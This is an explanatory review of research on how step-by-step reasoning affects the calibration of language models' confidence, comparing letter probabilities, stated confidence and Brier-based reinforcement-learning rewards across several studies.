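Suppose that a model reasons its way to B in 70% of samples and to C in the other 30%. After reasoning that ends with "so the answer must be B", almost no other letter makes sense, so the model might give B a probability of 0.99. In the other samples, it gives C a probability of 0.99 for the same reason. The chosen letter therefore has a probability of 0.99 in every sample, even though the model would often reach a different answer if sampled again.

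To recover the 70%, the letter probability has to be averaged over all the chains of reasoning the model might write:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(B \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the overall probability of an answer is its average probability across all possible chains of reasoning, weighted by how likely each chain is. Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of producing a chain that favours B and a 0.3 chance of producing one that favours C. If B has a probability of 0.99 after the first kind and 0.01 after the second, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. No one can list every chain, but the share of sampled chains that end in B estimates this probability.

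When a model reasons before answering, the probability it assigns to its final letter can be much higher than its accuracy. Suppose a model answers B in 70% of its replies to each of a set of questions and C in the other 30%, always giving the chosen letter a probability of 0.99. If B is right on 70% of the questions and C on the rest, a single reply is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so the letter probability is too high by 0.41. Choosing the most common answer and using the share of replies that agree as the confidence gives 70% accuracy at a confidence of 0.70. Agreement isn't always this well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it made base models underconfident on mathematics problems.

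In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason, then measured the probability it gave its answers after reasoning on open questions from HotpotQA. The model was right 63% of the time, and its answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, almost the 0.37 it would have had if it had been certain of every answer. They explain that the model typically commits to an answer while reasoning. The probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, so the small differences near 1 contained some information.

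Pawitan and Holmes found that, when told to think again, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed their answers much less often if they had first worked through a structured reasoning plan.

### The same questions with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on all of MMLU, more than 15,000 questions, with two prompts. They asked for only a letter in one prompt, and for at least three steps of reasoning followed by a letter in the other. Each prompt included one solved example. The researchers read the answer letter's probability at the letter's position in the reply, which avoided the mismatch between first tokens and written answers.

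Reasoning raised every model's average confidence in both its right and its wrong answers. The rise was larger for wrong answers, partly because confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room to rise. Confidence in wrong answers can rise without any loss of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model improves from 70% accuracy at a confidence of 0.7 to 90% accuracy at 0.9, its confidence in its wrong answers also rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

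ECE is a better test. The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same answer with both prompts.

| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, after reasoning | Same answers, direct | Same answers, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
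| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Reasoning before answering worsened calibration over all questions for five models, though the change for Gemma 2 was tiny. It improved calibration for both GPT models. Their confidence also rose, so the improvement presumably came from higher accuracy.

On questions where a model gave the same answer with both prompts, its accuracy is identical, so any change in ECE comes from its confidence. ECE rose for all seven models, which means better answers did not justify the extra confidence.

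The Brier scores support the claim that reasoning harms calibration less clearly. Over all questions, they rose (worsened) for four models and fell for Gemma 2 and both GPT models. These scores seem to sum the errors over all four options, which makes them about twice as large as scores for the chosen answer alone. GPT-4o's score after reasoning was 0.22, exactly what a model would score if it were certain of every answer and wrong on 11% of them. Such a model would have an ECE of 0.11, which also matches GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been nearly certain of every answer after reasoning.

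Even bad reasoning can raise a model's confidence. Asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, a model described all four as symptoms and then correctly chose bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it gave the same answer directly. In another reply, a coherent but wrong argument led to a letter probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. Fu and colleagues picked both examples by hand, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

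### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Other research found that reasoning improved calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Both kinds of model had to reason step by step, assess their confidence, and choose one of ten phrases to express it, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

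Four of the six datasets were multiple-choice: the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro and of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, had open factual questions. Yoon and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each. These are the multiple-choice ECEs for three of the pairs, with the ordinary assistant first:

| Models | MMLU-Pro, maths | MMLU-Pro, other | SuperGPQA, maths | SuperGPQA, other |
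|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.094, 0.105 | 0.230, 0.039 | 0.230, 0.115 | 0.431, 0.245 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.067, 0.072 | 0.250, 0.124 | 0.208, 0.112 | 0.460, 0.327 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.156, 0.036 | 0.285, 0.191 | 0.336, 0.205 | 0.494, 0.396 |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every metric in 33 of 36 settings. The three exceptions all involved AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary assistants tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they tended to pick the closest option and report 85%. This difference in confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

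The count of 33 is slightly too favourable. For the multiple-choice sets, it seems to cover only the Brier score and AUROC, and including ECE would make R1-Distill-Qwen on MMLU-Pro mathematics a fourth exception. The published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are also identical to three decimal places on all six datasets. One model's results are probably a copying error, which would leave 30 separate settings and 27 wins.

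Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration. GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 both got 40.2% of the non-mathematics SuperGPQA questions right, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.133 lower.

The results also depended on the scale models used to report confidence. When models wrote a number instead of choosing a phrase, the reasoning models still had lower ECEs on TriviaQA in all four pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, but on NonambigQA they had lower ECEs in only one pair. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4.

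### Exploring alternatives and backtracking

To find out what caused the gains, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. The edits removed either expressions of uncertainty, such as "maybe", or every passage in which the model explored an alternative or backtracked. These tests used only the open questions.

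| Reasoning the model was given | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without expressions of uncertainty | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened calibration the most, leaving the model about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed, so the decline came from changes in the model's confidence. This may be because rejected alternatives show how close the decision was. However, the edit also shortened the text and removed any expressions of uncertainty in the deleted passages, and either change could have contributed.

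Long reasoning could also help ordinary assistants. Adding three examples of it to the prompt lowered GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.084 with the simpler prompt in the main experiment, but 0.029 is still much lower.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Fu and colleagues compared no reasoning with brief reasoning and measured letter probabilities, while Yoon and colleagues compared ordinary reasoning with longer reasoning and measured stated confidence. Both results could hold for the same model. A model that weighs B against C at length and concludes B could give that letter a probability of 0.99, because the letter has to match the conclusion. It could still describe its answer as only "likely", because stated confidence can reflect the doubts in its reasoning.

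Yoon and colleagues also cut each chain of reasoning short at ten points and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each one. On NonambigQA, ordinary assistants had their best Brier scores before any reasoning, while reasoning models improved steadily as they reasoned. Brief, one-sided reasoning therefore did not improve calibration in either study, whichever measure the researchers used.

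Neither study took both measures from the same replies, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the kind of reasoning. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested stated confidence on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA. R1-Distill-Qwen learned from examples of long reasoning, and Skywork had reinforcement learning on top of that. As in the comparison of questions with and without options, mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE.

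| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary assistant | 39.4% | 0.411 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.6% | 0.217 | 0.84 |
| Skywork-32B | 63.6% | 0.174 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 48.5% | 0.354 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.7% | 0.082 | 0.77 |

If the errors were all overconfidence, mean confidence stayed near 0.8 and calibration improved mostly because accuracy rose toward that level. The reasoning models were also better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.603 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.798 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which higher accuracy alone doesn't explain.

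The smaller reasoning models did worse on open factual questions. On SimpleQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.702, compared with 0.623 for the ordinary assistant. It also declined far fewer questions across two factual datasets, 76 compared with the ordinary assistant's 2,492. These ECEs cover only attempted questions, so the reasoning model's figure includes many questions that the ordinary assistant declined.

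### Longer reasoning

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four of their five datasets were multiple-choice, including GPQA and parts of MMLU. The models often reported more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident as reasoning effort rose from low to high.

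Mei and colleagues gave models their earlier reasoning and asked them to find flaws in it, then rate their answers again without changing them. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not consistently improve further. They concluded that the quality of the reasoning mattered more than its length.

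Zeng and colleagues compared replies to different questions and found that models stated higher confidence after shorter reasoning. This is compatible with Mei and colleagues' findings, because a model may write more when a question is hard and still become more confident when made to spend longer on the same question.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on statements about climate science grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. The maximum budget was 24,576 tokens, so this result is better evidence about the effect of adding a little reasoning than about the effect of reasoning for too long. The model was also predicting how confident experts were in each statement rather than judging its own answers.

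*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) does not adequately support its claim that long reasoning causes overconfidence. The study compared reasoning budgets for one 8-billion-parameter model on 47 trick questions, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The ECE values and this gap can't both be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

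### Phrases that go with high confidence

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for superficial features of reasoning text that affect a model's confidence. They tested nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, adding "So, the answer is" to each model's reasoning and measuring the probabilities of the options. The six reasoning models had ECEs of 0.19 to 0.42. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, so for some of them these probabilities were almost useless for detecting errors.

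A regression estimated which words and phrases were associated with high or low confidence. In a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "wait" was associated with higher confidence and "perhaps" with lower. The same phrase could be associated with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another. Some associations probably reflected the question's subject. For the corresponding Qwen model, "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem" were associated with low confidence, most likely because they came from mathematics problems.

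Ozaki and colleagues tested whether certain phrases cause high confidence by telling each model to avoid the five most associated with it. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, and the researchers concluded that the phrases affect confidence. But if the phrases raise confidence, telling models to use them should have made overconfidence worse, and it also lowered ECE in five of the nine. The change in instructions may therefore have affected ECE more than the phrases did.

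Avoiding the phrases lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.245 to 0.079, the largest fall for any reasoning model, but it also lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give on four options. The experiment shows that letter probabilities after reasoning are sensitive to the prompt, but it doesn't establish which words are responsible.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because the reward is the same whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

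$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to the probability p that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while reporting 1 gives 0.40. Choosing an answer with a 30% chance and reporting 0.3 gives only 0.09.

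The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reported a confidence of 0.7 would receive −0.21 on average, while one that deliberately answered nonsense with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. Nonsense would also score higher if log loss replaced the Brier term and the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, since that answer would receive 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, on average. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer, and Damani and colleagues prove that this limit removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

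In one study, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them. It was then tested on HotpotQA and six other datasets, two of which, CommonsenseQA and GPQA, are multiple-choice.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other six | ECE, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
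| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, so it must have stated nearly full confidence in every answer. That model was not trained to state confidence, so the separate classifier is a fairer comparison. The classifier did almost as well as the model trained with the Brier term, but it required training and running a second large model.

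Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration on new tasks, but Zeng and colleagues found that it improved calibration on reasoning questions. The starting models may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues used models that had already learned long reasoning from examples, while Damani and colleagues used a base model whose replies to HotpotQA questions averaged only 92 tokens after ordinary reinforcement learning.

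Adding the Brier term to the reward improved calibration more than having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA even without the analysis. Asking the model trained without the term to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Better confidence estimates can also improve the choice among sampled answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence in it, which gave higher average accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. But on datasets other than HotpotQA, the model's average confidences in different answers to the same question often summed to more than 1, so it was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.
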